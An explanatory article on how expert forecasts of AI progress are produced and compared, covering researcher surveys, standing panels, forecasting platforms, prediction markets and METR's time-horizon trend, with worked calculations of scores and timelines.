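# How expert forecasts of AI are made, and whether interdisciplinary panels should review them

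## What is an expert forecast of AI, and who makes them?

An expert forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) is a statement about AI's future, usually with a date or a probability, from someone who knows the technology, the economy, or forecasting. Some forecasts are about what AI systems will be able to do, such as pass a test or take over a kind of work, and others are about what AI will change, such as employment or economic growth. People easily confuse the two, and experts who seem to contradict each other are sometimes answering different questions.

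For example, in October 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years. By AGI he means a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. In June 2026 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital, by roughly 0.55% over a decade. He puts the gain in GDP at 1% to 1.5%, according to Lichtenberg's *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (2026).

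It is hard to believe both that a machine will match the human brain by 2029 and that AI will make the economy about 1% larger by 2036. Acemoglu's economic forecast starts from the product of four inputs, not from any view about brains. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, from the MIT Stone Center, lists them: the share of GDP in tasks that AI can affect (20%), the share of those tasks that firms can profitably automate (23%), the average cost saving (27%) and labor's share of the value added (53.5%). Their product, 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535, is about 0.0066, which matches the 0.66% that Acemoglu gave as a ceiling in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024).

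The inputs reflect an unstated view of AI's capability, because the share of tasks that AI can affect depends on how good AI gets, but they include no date for AGI. Acemoglu states such a view openly in a separate forecast, that AI will change only 5% of jobs in ten years. He calls that 5% "no more than a guesstimate" and bases it on a judgment of what AI can do and how it could develop through the late 2020s, according to Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*. He also told Lichtenberg that really large gains from automation would need something close to AGI. He doubts that AGI is near, and on that point he and Hassabis do disagree.

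Much of the gap could remain even if Acemoglu changed his mind about AGI, because one can accept Hassabis's date and still not expect an economic explosion. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) say that an explosion in capabilities is already happening. Yet they think 4–5% a year is a much more reasonable baseline for growth over the next 10 to 15 years than the 10–15% that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested. Growth of 4.7% a year would double an economy in 15 years. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median forecast for world growth five years after AGI was 7.4%, though only 35 people answered.

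### Three stages

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) wrote *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* for RAND, an American policy research organization, and language models drafted most of the prose under human direction and checking. They distinguish three stages that can be used to sort such cases. The first is capability, when some system can do the task, probably inside the company that developed it. The second is deployment, when companies build the capability into widely used products and workflows. The third is measurable change in society, such as in productivity, labor markets, national security or the balance between states.

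Computer scientists and AI researchers typically forecast when AI will have a capability, while economists typically forecast when that capability will change society. So a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

Experts disagree about how much time separates the stages. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing. ChatGPT, by contrast, had 100 million users within two months of its release, and Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable systems might speed up their own deployment. An economist who assumes a lag like that of electrification and a technologist who assumes no lag are both making forecasts about deployment, even if they don't say so.

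A capability forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do. An effects forecast predicts what AI will change in the world. A timeline predicts when a named level of AI will arrive, as a date or a spread of dates.

### What counts as AGI

A timeline depends on the level of AI capability being forecast, and AGI has no agreed definition. Sarma and colleagues collect most of the definitions in use. The table adds two from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, and one from Metaculus.

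| Term | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| AGI as economic work | AI does most economically valuable work at or above human level |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labor (FAOL) | Machines could fully automate every occupation |
| General AI on Metaculus | One system meets four conditions, among them a long Turing test and robotic manipulation |
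| Cognitive equivalence | AI matches a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains |
| Automated AI research | AI does all or nearly all of AI research and development |
| Transformative AI | AI changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did |

OpenAI's charter uses the economic definition, as do Sarma and colleagues for the most part. RAND Europe (2025) narrows it to cognitive work, which leaves out manual labor. Even the same term can have different meanings. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human, which is a far lower bar than AI Impacts sets for the same term.

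The Turing test on Metaculus lasts two hours, and the judges can send text, images and audio, according to the copy of the rules in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025) calls the Metaculus definition too strict, because an AI could do remote office work long before it could handle objects, but also too loose, because it doesn't require long projects or new scientific ideas. Transformative AI is defined by its effect, so a forecast of when it will arrive is an effects forecast, even though it sounds like a technical one.

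Hassabis's definition is among the stricter ones because it includes all of the brain's capabilities, so a loose definition does not explain his early date.

### Probabilities, medians and scores

Careful forecasters usually give a probability, such as a 50% chance that something happens by 2030, rather than a single date. The median date has half of the probability before it and half after. On Metaculus in the second half of 2026, the median for general AI was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. A headline that gives only 2030 leaves out how uncertain the forecasters are.

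Surveys add a second median, taken across experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives an even chance that by 2030 an AI model will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Each expert has a range of possible dates in mind, and 2030 is the median of their individual medians.

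Resolution means settling a question by a stated rule once the outcome is known. Metaculus users once forecast whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI. OpenAI did not, and the question resolved as "no". A forecast can be scored only if its question can be settled, so platforms choose narrow, checkable targets. Sarma and colleagues suspect that this choice alone makes forecast dates earlier on such platforms than in surveys, because narrow targets are easier to meet.

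Once questions have resolved, outsiders can check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy should occur. AGI can arrive at most once, so nobody can build up a record on it, and the evidence has to come from questions that resolve sooner.

For a single event the usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

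Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose Ana gives an 80% chance that some AI model will complete a certain eight-hour programming task by the end of the year, and Ben gives 30%. If a model does, Ana scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and Ben scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If none does, Ana scores 0.64 and Ben scores 0.09. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 either way. One event is weak evidence of who forecasts better, because events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance still fail to happen one time in five.

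The score also rewards honest reporting. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p. Their expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so exaggerating worsens the expected score.

Squaring an error removes its direction. A forecast is too fast if it predicted more progress than occurred by its date, and too slow if it predicted less. Averaging p − o without squaring it, over many questions about progress, recovers the direction. A result above zero means the forecasts were too fast, and a result below zero means they were too slow. "Optimistic" and "pessimistic" are worse terms, since many people who expect AGI soon also dread it. When 80,000 Hours calls researchers' past estimates "too pessimistic", it means too slow. In 2022 the researchers expected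 AI to write simple Python code around 2027, and models could do it by 2024 at the latest.

### Who makes the forecasts

Leaders of AI companies see the next generation of systems before anyone else, but they also have products to sell and money to raise. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, judged in early 2025 that these leaders had been among the most accurate forecasters of recent progress, though they had still expected it to come faster than it did.

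Hassabis has several interests. He is chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and chairs DeepMind, whose daily management he gave up in August 2026. He also runs the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs, which raised $2.1 billion in 2026, as Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) reports. In December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* traces the change, and also reports his acknowledgement that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. That is a reason to read his dates with some care, and forecasts given in interviews have no Brier score, a measure of forecasting accuracy.

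AI Impacts runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which goes to thousands of researchers who have published at leading AI venues. Most of them understand the technology and have less to gain from a given answer than a company head does, but publishing papers on one type of algorithm is poor training for predicting a whole field. The Forecasting Research Institute studies forecasting. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts the same questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Metaculus, a public benefit corporation, pools forecasts from anyone who chooses to take part. About 1,900 people have answered its question on general AI, and they are probably more enthusiastic about AI than most people.

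Three other groups work more from measurements and models. Epoch AI tracks trends such as the computing power used to train AI. METR tests AI models and estimates their time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The AI Futures Project builds timelines and scenarios, the best known of which is *AI 2027*. According to the summary that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI 2027* drew on trend extrapolation, wargames, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI, where co-author Daniel Kokotajlo used to work.

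Much of this work depends on philanthropy, some of it from the same funder. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has made grants to AI Impacts, the Forecasting Research Institute, Metaculus and Epoch AI. Ajeya Cotra also built an influential model of AGI dates for it. Agreement among these groups therefore deserves less weight than agreement among groups without a common funder, though the shared funding does not make any of their forecasts wrong. Sarma and colleagues, whose work RAND funded from operating income and philanthropic gifts, argue that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict.

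Official bodies and banks mostly forecast AI's economic effects. The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI-related investment added half a percentage point to American growth in 2025, according to Gulf News' *IMF says AI could transform economic policy*. Wall Street economists expect the American economy to grow by 1.9% to 2.5% in 2027, and Goldman Sachs's chief US economist doesn't expect AI to displace workers faster until at least 2028, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades*. Such forecasts cover only the next year or two and concern quantities that statistical offices already measure, so they are much easier to score than forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

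### The proposal to review them

People often propose that a panel of AI researchers, economists, social scientists and ethicists review technical forecasts before governments or the public rely on them. Their usual reason is that they suspect technologists expect too much too soon.

Sarma and colleagues want something similar for different reasons. They would bring in econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and complex systems researchers, because current forecasting relies on a narrow set of methods and fields. They value structured disagreement over consensus, and they want independent teams to test influential models as rigorously as climate models are tested.

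A review could do three things, and each needs its own test. First, it could change the forecast date, for example by moving a group of technologists from 2029 to 2034. Once enough questions have resolved, anyone can compare the scores of the forecasts from before and after review. The change helps only if it moves the forecast closer to what happens, and a panel that sets out to curb optimism will make a forecast less accurate if its date was already too late.

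It could also change the question. An economist may accept the 2029 date but still want to know when firms will have reorganized around the new systems, or how the date would move if governments restricted the supply of chips. Sarma and colleagues favor conditional questions like the second, because an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a policy would change that chance. Answers to the old and new questions can't be compared by Brier score, so the new answer should be judged by whether it is more useful to the person who has to decide.

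A review could also leave the forecasts alone and expose their assumptions. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu and got a productivity gain of 6.8% over ten years, about ten times his. The MIT Stone Center lists the inputs side by side, which is more informative than comparing the totals. Labor's share is nearly the same in both calculations, but Aghion and Bunel assume a cost saving 50% larger and about twice the share of tasks worth automating. The largest difference is in how much of the economy AI can affect at all, which they put at 60% and Acemoglu at 20%. A computer scientist could help an economist estimate that share.

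## How do surveys, standing panels and markets turn opinions into forecasts?

Surveys, expert panels and forecasting platforms collect numbers and combine them by a fixed procedure, because nobody can average or score an opinion as vague as that machines will outdo people at everything "in a few decades". The choice of procedure greatly affects the forecast. In the longest-running survey of AI researchers, two wordings of nearly the same question produce dates more than fifty years apart.

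That survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Katja Grace of AI Impacts led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 and kept the questions almost identical, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

### From three answers to one date

AI Impacts picks its experts by where they have published, not by reputation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round. The organizers collected about 21,800 names from the previous year's papers at five conferences and in one journal, and found email addresses for 20,066. About 1,600 emails bounced. Of the researchers they reached, 2,778 (15%) replied. Most could claim $50 for taking part, because payment had brought in many more answers in a small trial. The invitation gave the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views about AI's dangers would have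 no special reason to accept or refuse.

Each respondent sees only some of the questions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covers every task that people do. Respondents estimating when it will arrive are told to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

Half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take until the chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has arrived reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate the chance that HLMI will arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person's answers give three points on a curve that shows how this probability rises over time.

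Take a respondent who gives the median answer to each fixed-probability question in 2023: a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. (The medians come from Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, and no single person need have given all three.) The analysts fit a gamma distribution to the three points. This is a family of curves often used for waiting times, and two numbers, a shape and a scale, fix each curve. The analysts choose the two numbers that make this sum as small as possible:

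(0.10 − F(5))² + (0.50 − F(20))² + (0.90 − F(50))²

F(t) is the curve's probability of arrival within t years. The best fit has a shape of about 1.57 and a scale of about 15.75 years. It gives 10%, 51% and 89% at the three points, close to the respondent's answers. It also gives probabilities for years the respondent never considered, such as 24% within 10 years and 82% within 40.

The analysts then average the probabilities from all the curves for each calendar year. The headline date is the year in which that average reaches 50%. The 2023 headline date was 2047. That year is therefore not the date the median researcher gave, although many people describe it that way.

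The analysts average probabilities for each year rather than dates, because "never" answers would distort an average of dates. Some respondents wrote "never", which the analysts entered as 100 million years. On the question about automating every occupation, the mean answer for a 50% chance was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. In an average of probabilities, a "never" answer counts as zero for every year, which lowers the average without dominating it.

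The form of the question also has a large effect. Respondents who were given fixed years gave median probabilities of 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. The curve in the example gives 24%, 51% and 82% for the same years. Since AI Impacts assigned people to the two forms at random, the difference must come from the form. For the whole 2023 sample, the forecast chance of HLMI reached 50% in 17 years when the question fixed the probabilities, and in 34 years when it fixed the years. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give them equal weight, and their 2047 date is a compromise between about 2040 and about 2057.

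The fourth round went out in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, when the answers were 21 months old. The table combines this round's dates, as given in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), with those from the journal version of the 2023 paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. FAOL stands for full automation of labor, which concerns whole occupations rather than tasks.

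| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

(AI Impacts originally reported 2059 for the 2022 round. Later changes to its code and data cleaning moved the date by a year.)

In 2016, surveyed researchers thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 45 years away, and by the end of 2024 they thought it was 18. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT appeared. AI Impacts also expanded its survey from two publication venues to six in that period, but respondents from the original two had similar views to the rest, so the wider sample does not explain the change.

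The dates for concrete tasks moved much less. Both rounds asked about the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good high school essay. The expected dates came forward by one year on average, and for 11 of the tasks they moved later. Researchers brought their HLMI date forward by 13 years, which is odd when their dates for the tasks along the way changed so little. The year's news may have changed their general sense of how close advanced AI was, and the HLMI date may mostly reflect that sense.

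### Why HLMI and FAOL are decades apart

Survey forecasts put full automation of labor (FAOL) later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), by 69 years in the 2023 survey and 56 years in the 2024 survey. The gap is puzzling because jobs consist of tasks, and if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which job they could not do.

The gap appears in the raw answers, so curve fitting and averaging did not create it. In 2023, among respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for a number of years, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. The gap was also present in the 2016 survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that survey's median answers for FAOL as 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance.

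Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues undisrupted. Some people may picture physical work when they think of an occupation but not when they think of a task. Others may have estimated when firms would actually automate every job, although they were told to consider only when it would be feasible.

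The preceding questions also differ. Before they reach FAOL, respondents estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name an occupation they think will be among the last to be automated, and estimate a date for that too. The most common choices were jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences. This sequence looks like the most promising explanation, since someone who has just thought about the job that seems hardest to automate will probably give a late date for all jobs. The disruption clause seems a weaker explanation, because it could account for most of the gap only if respondents expected a catastrophe or a ban to hold science back for decades. AI Impacts could test both ideas by giving random groups the FAOL question without the earlier questions, or with the clause added.

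A third estimate in the 2023 survey is based on how far respondents said their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. Analysts extended that pace forward, and the median projection reached human level in 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This is some evidence for the earlier HLMI date, but the projection assumes a constant pace, and most respondents thought progress in their area had sped up.

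### What Adamczewski's reanalysis changed

Tom Adamczewski reworked the 2023 data and questioned each step between the raw answers and the published date. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it often cannot match all three of a respondent's answers. One respondent gave the event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma with more flexible curves that match all three answers exactly, but the combined forecast hardly changed.

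Adamczewski also took the median probability for each year instead of the mean. Suppose five people give an event chances of 0%, 1%, 5%, 60% and 90% by some early year. The mean is 31% and the median is 5%. For a much later year they might give 0%, 60%, 95%, 99% and 100%, with a mean of 71% and a median of 95%. The median starts lower than the mean and ends higher, so the combined forecast looks more confident. With the mean, the analysts' curve for FAOL does not reach 80% until 2843, because a minority of respondents think it will take centuries or never happen. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better choice.

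Treating HLMI and FAOL as two versions of one question, and pooling the answers with equal weight, moved the headline date from 2047 to 2073. The pooled forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 26-year difference comes from the decision to count the FAOL answers, which most people who cite the survey ignore, and not from any new information about what researchers believe. Of the first 20 works that Adamczewski found citing the 2023 results, seven gave a date for human-level AI. Six of those gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

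Pooling solves the problem of selective quotation, but it produces a date midway between two answers that probably can't both be right. If the job questions that precede the FAOL question push its dates later, including those dates makes the forecast worse. Adamczewski's proposal to show how widely people differ is easier to accept. On the pooled question, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities ranging from 1% to 60% for 2048. The narrow band in the original charts shows only how precisely a sample of this size estimates the average. It narrowed in 2023 because more people answered, not because they agreed more.

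### Who is missing from the sample

In the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Portfolio also reports the researchers' warning that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the sample. Those companies publish less than they used to at the venues where AI Impacts finds names. If their staff share the early dates that their chief executives give in public, the survey's date is later than the one the field as a whole would give.

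In 2023, researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were also only 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and those who did reply expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) about 11 years earlier than other respondents. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate, though they made up only about a tenth of the population surveyed.

Sarma and colleagues worry that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, while some critics suspect that people concerned about AI risk are keener to answer. In 2023, however, only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts can compare the country, gender and career of people who replied with those of people who didn't, but not their opinions.

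By design, nobody is invited for their knowledge of labor markets, regulation or the history of technology, which leaves a different kind of gap. The evidence so far does not show that this gap made the forecasts too optimistic. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that AI experts had underestimated the pace of progress over the previous 18 months, though by less than superforecasters or the public.

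### A panel that answers again and again

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes some of the people whom ESPAI leaves out because they rarely publish at AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 339 experts for their standing in one of several fields, including leading AI scientists, people from the AI industry, economists and policy researchers. Choosing experts this way depends more on the organizers' judgment than writing to every author does. About 1,400 especially engaged members of the public answer alongside the experts and the superforecasters, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

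Panelists get a new set of questions, or wave, roughly every month. They forecast quantities and dates by giving quantiles. The 25% quantile of a date, for example, is the year by which the panelist thinks there is a 25% chance that the event will have happened. Panelists also write down their reasons, so a reader can see whether two people who both answer 2050 expect the same obstacles, which can't be learned from an ESPAI date.

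Because the same people return, the institute can see who changed their minds. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, panelists forecast how AI would rank by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technological importance. On this scale, electricity is a technology of the century (level 8) and agriculture a technology of the millennium (level 9). Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than one level. In ESPAI, by contrast, a change between rounds always combines changes in opinion with changes in who responded.

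Quantiles also make it possible to separate two kinds of uncertainty. One is the doubt in each forecaster's own mind, and the other is disagreement between forecasters. Statisticians write this as

total variance = average variance within forecasters + variance between their means

In LEAP's forecasts, 49% of the variation comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement among forecasters. Suppose, similarly, that two experts forecast a date, one centering on 2040 and the other on 2060, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. The average variance within their forecasts is 10² = 100. Their means lie 10 years on either side of 2050, so the variance between them is also 100, half of the total.

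Discussion during a review of forecasts might bring experts closer together, but even complete agreement would leave about half of the uncertainty in place. Experts can disagree very widely on a single question. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it 30% or less.

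### LEAP's date for AGI

In Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI for panelists as a system that anyone can buy and that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, measured by 2025 performance, in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labor.

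The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most LEAP panelists will agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI comes this century, so a forecaster who held exactly these median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, not 50%. Their overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057, when the conditional chance reached 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%, halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. This is approximate, because the experts who gave the median answer to one question may not have given it to the other.

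LEAP's experts put AGI at 2050, or about 2057 without the condition, while ESPAI's researchers put HLMI at 2042. This is strange because LEAP's AGI sounds much easier. It involves only non-physical work and can cost five times as much as people, whereas HLMI includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. LEAP's panelists also answered 16 months later, after a period of rapid progress.

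Part of this difference may come from who was asked, since LEAP includes economists and policy researchers. Part probably comes from the method, since ESPAI's date moves by 17 years between its two question forms. LEAP's definition is also harder to meet in some ways, because the system must be on sale, beat very good professionals and not just ordinary ones, and convince most of the panel.

### Questions that the panel settles itself

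The institute plans to use that last requirement to resolve the question. It will ask its panelists whether AI outperforms the best tenth of professionals in every office job, because no database has the answer. The question resolves as yes if more than half of the panelists agree.

This lets people forecast things that matter but have no official statistic, although they are then forecasting an opinion. A panelist who thinks AGI will arrive in 2040, and that most colleagues will take five years to admit it, should answer 2045. The result also depends on who is on the panel by then, because a panel with more economists could reach a majority in a different year from one with more computer scientists.

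Forecasts of opinion are easy to misreport. In 2025 the institute described a scenario of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and asked experts what share of LEAP panelists would later say that it came closest to the real state of AI. The average expert's answer was 23%. In its report on LEAP's first results, the institute presented this as a 23% probability that rapid progress would happen.

Under the post *Introducing LEAP* (2025) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that panelists had not given that probability and that nobody could derive it from their answers. The blogger titotal agreed and, according to the commenter, played an important part in getting the error fixed. The institute changed the report, which now describes the figure as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

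The two readings can differ widely. An expert who is certain that exactly 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario would answer 23% but see no chance that most of the panel will choose it. Another expert might see a 46% chance that just over half of the panel will choose it and a 54% chance that nobody will, which also gives an expected share of about 23%. The same answer is therefore compatible with any probability of a majority from zero to about 46%, so the commenter was right and the fault was more than a matter of wording.

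The AGI question in Wave 8 avoids this mistake because its 80% is a real probability. But it is the probability of a majority vote, so shortening it to "an 80% chance of AGI" is a smaller version of the same mistake.

### How Metaculus and prediction markets combine forecasts

ESPAI and LEAP choose whom to ask. Forecasting platforms let people choose themselves and then try to reward the accurate ones.

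On Metaculus, each participant in a question about a date enters a probability distribution over possible dates. The site averages these, giving more weight to recent forecasts. The result can change within days of a new model's release, while ESPAI's date changes only when AI Impacts publishes another round. Participants earn points under a scoring rule that, like the Brier score, rewards honest probabilities. They can usually see the current community forecast before they enter their own, which helps newcomers but makes the forecasts less independent. The date for general AI therefore reflects fewer than 1,900 independent opinions, although 1,900 people contributed to it.

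In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 70% should be willing to buy at 60 cents, and each purchase pushes the price up. People then read the price as a probability.

It is a weighted average of the traders' beliefs, at least in a standard model of cautious betting in which traders maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth. A trader with wealth w who believes the chance is q will, at price P, want to hold w(q − P) / (P(1 − P)) contracts, where a negative number means betting against the event. Every contract needs someone on the other side, so these holdings must add up to zero. That gives

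P = (w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Suppose Ana gives an event an 80% chance and has $300 to trade with, while Ben gives it 30% and has $100. The market price settles at (300 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.3) / 400 = 0.675, or 67.5%. A survey that counted them equally would report 55%. Weighting by money makes sense if Ana has more because she was right in the past, since the market then gives more influence to people with better records. It makes less sense if the extra money comes from a larger salary.

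Traders gain that influence only when questions resolve, and questions about AGI may not resolve for decades. A long wait also gives people less reason to trade. If you pay 60 cents for a contract you believe is worth 70, your expected return is 17%. That is attractive if the contract resolves within a year, but over 20 years it amounts to less than 0.8% a year, and a savings account would do better.

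When a contract takes decades to pay out, its price can differ widely from what traders believe. Suppose every trader thinks an event 20 years away has a 70% chance, and each could earn 4% a year elsewhere. One dollar in 20 years is then worth about 46 cents today. A trader would pay at most 0.7 × 46 = 32 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, and 0.3 × 46 = 14 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If the two contracts together always cost $1, nobody wants to buy either one while the price of the first is between 32 and 86 cents. The market could show 40% or 80% for years, although every trader believes the chance is 70%. An exchange can shrink this range by paying interest on the money traders have tied up.

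Markets have a further problem with AGI, because some traders have little reason to bet on it even if they are sure it is coming. Some think it would make everyone rich and others think it would kill everyone, and in either case a dollar paid out afterwards would be worth little to them.

Metaculus participants stake no money and Manifold traders use play money, so neither platform has the interest problem. But points that arrive in the 2030s are also a weak reward. A participant who wants to climb the rankings will spend time on questions that close next month, and may not revisit an old AGI forecast for a long time.

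Forecasting platforms need targets that can be checked, so Metaculus defines general AI by four tests. The system has to pass a two-hour Turing test and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. It must also average at least 90% on a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of fields, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve at least 90% of interview-style programming problems at the first attempt. The exam and the programming problems date from 2020 and 2021 and are no longer much of an obstacle. The date when a system meets the definition now depends mostly on the robotics needed to build the car and on whether anyone stages the Turing test.

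A narrow target can also make the forecast date later. An AI company may see no point in teaching its best system to build model cars, or in hiring judges for a long conversation. The Metaculus question would then stay open long after many people had concluded that AGI was here. A forecaster who expects this should give Metaculus a later date than their own date for AGI, just as a LEAP panelist should allow for colleagues who are slow to agree.

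## How do trend lines and models produce a date?

Forecasters who use a trend line or a model estimate inputs, such as how fast an ability is growing and what level of it would count as AGI, and calculate the date from those. Anyone can then change an input and see how far the date moves. In two of the best-known models, changing a single input can move the date by about twenty years.

### How METR measures a time horizon

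The most widely used trend line comes from METR, whose *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR first works out how long a person takes to do each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates. Each AI model then attempts every task six times.

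Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks. METR fits a falling curve to each model's results, which one can write as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is 50%. If h is one hour and b is 1, the model succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

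A one-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, and the model often finishes a task of that difficulty several times faster than a person would. METR times people who are new to each project, whom it compares to new hires or freelancers. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what someone who knows the project well does in a day.

METR then plots each model's horizon against its release date. The horizons have grown roughly exponentially:

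H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

H0 is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time in months. METR also tried fitting a straight line and a hyperbola to the horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025, but the exponential fit much better. METR rejected an S-shaped curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing, and without a slowdown nobody can estimate where such a curve would level off.

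### From a doubling time to a date

In March 2025 the best public model had a horizon of about one hour, and the long-run doubling time was about seven months. At that rate the horizon would be 2^(20/7), or about 7 hours, 20 months later in November 2026. With a doubling time of 3.6 months it would be 2^(20/3.6), or about 47 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured figure of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026 and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Growth from 1 hour to 27 hours in 20 months is one doubling every 4.2 months, so the 3.6-month rate probably did not hold for the whole period.

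The comparison is rough because METR had changed the tasks, and nobody knows exactly what the March 2025 model would have scored on the new ones. METR considered any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable on the old tasks. The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

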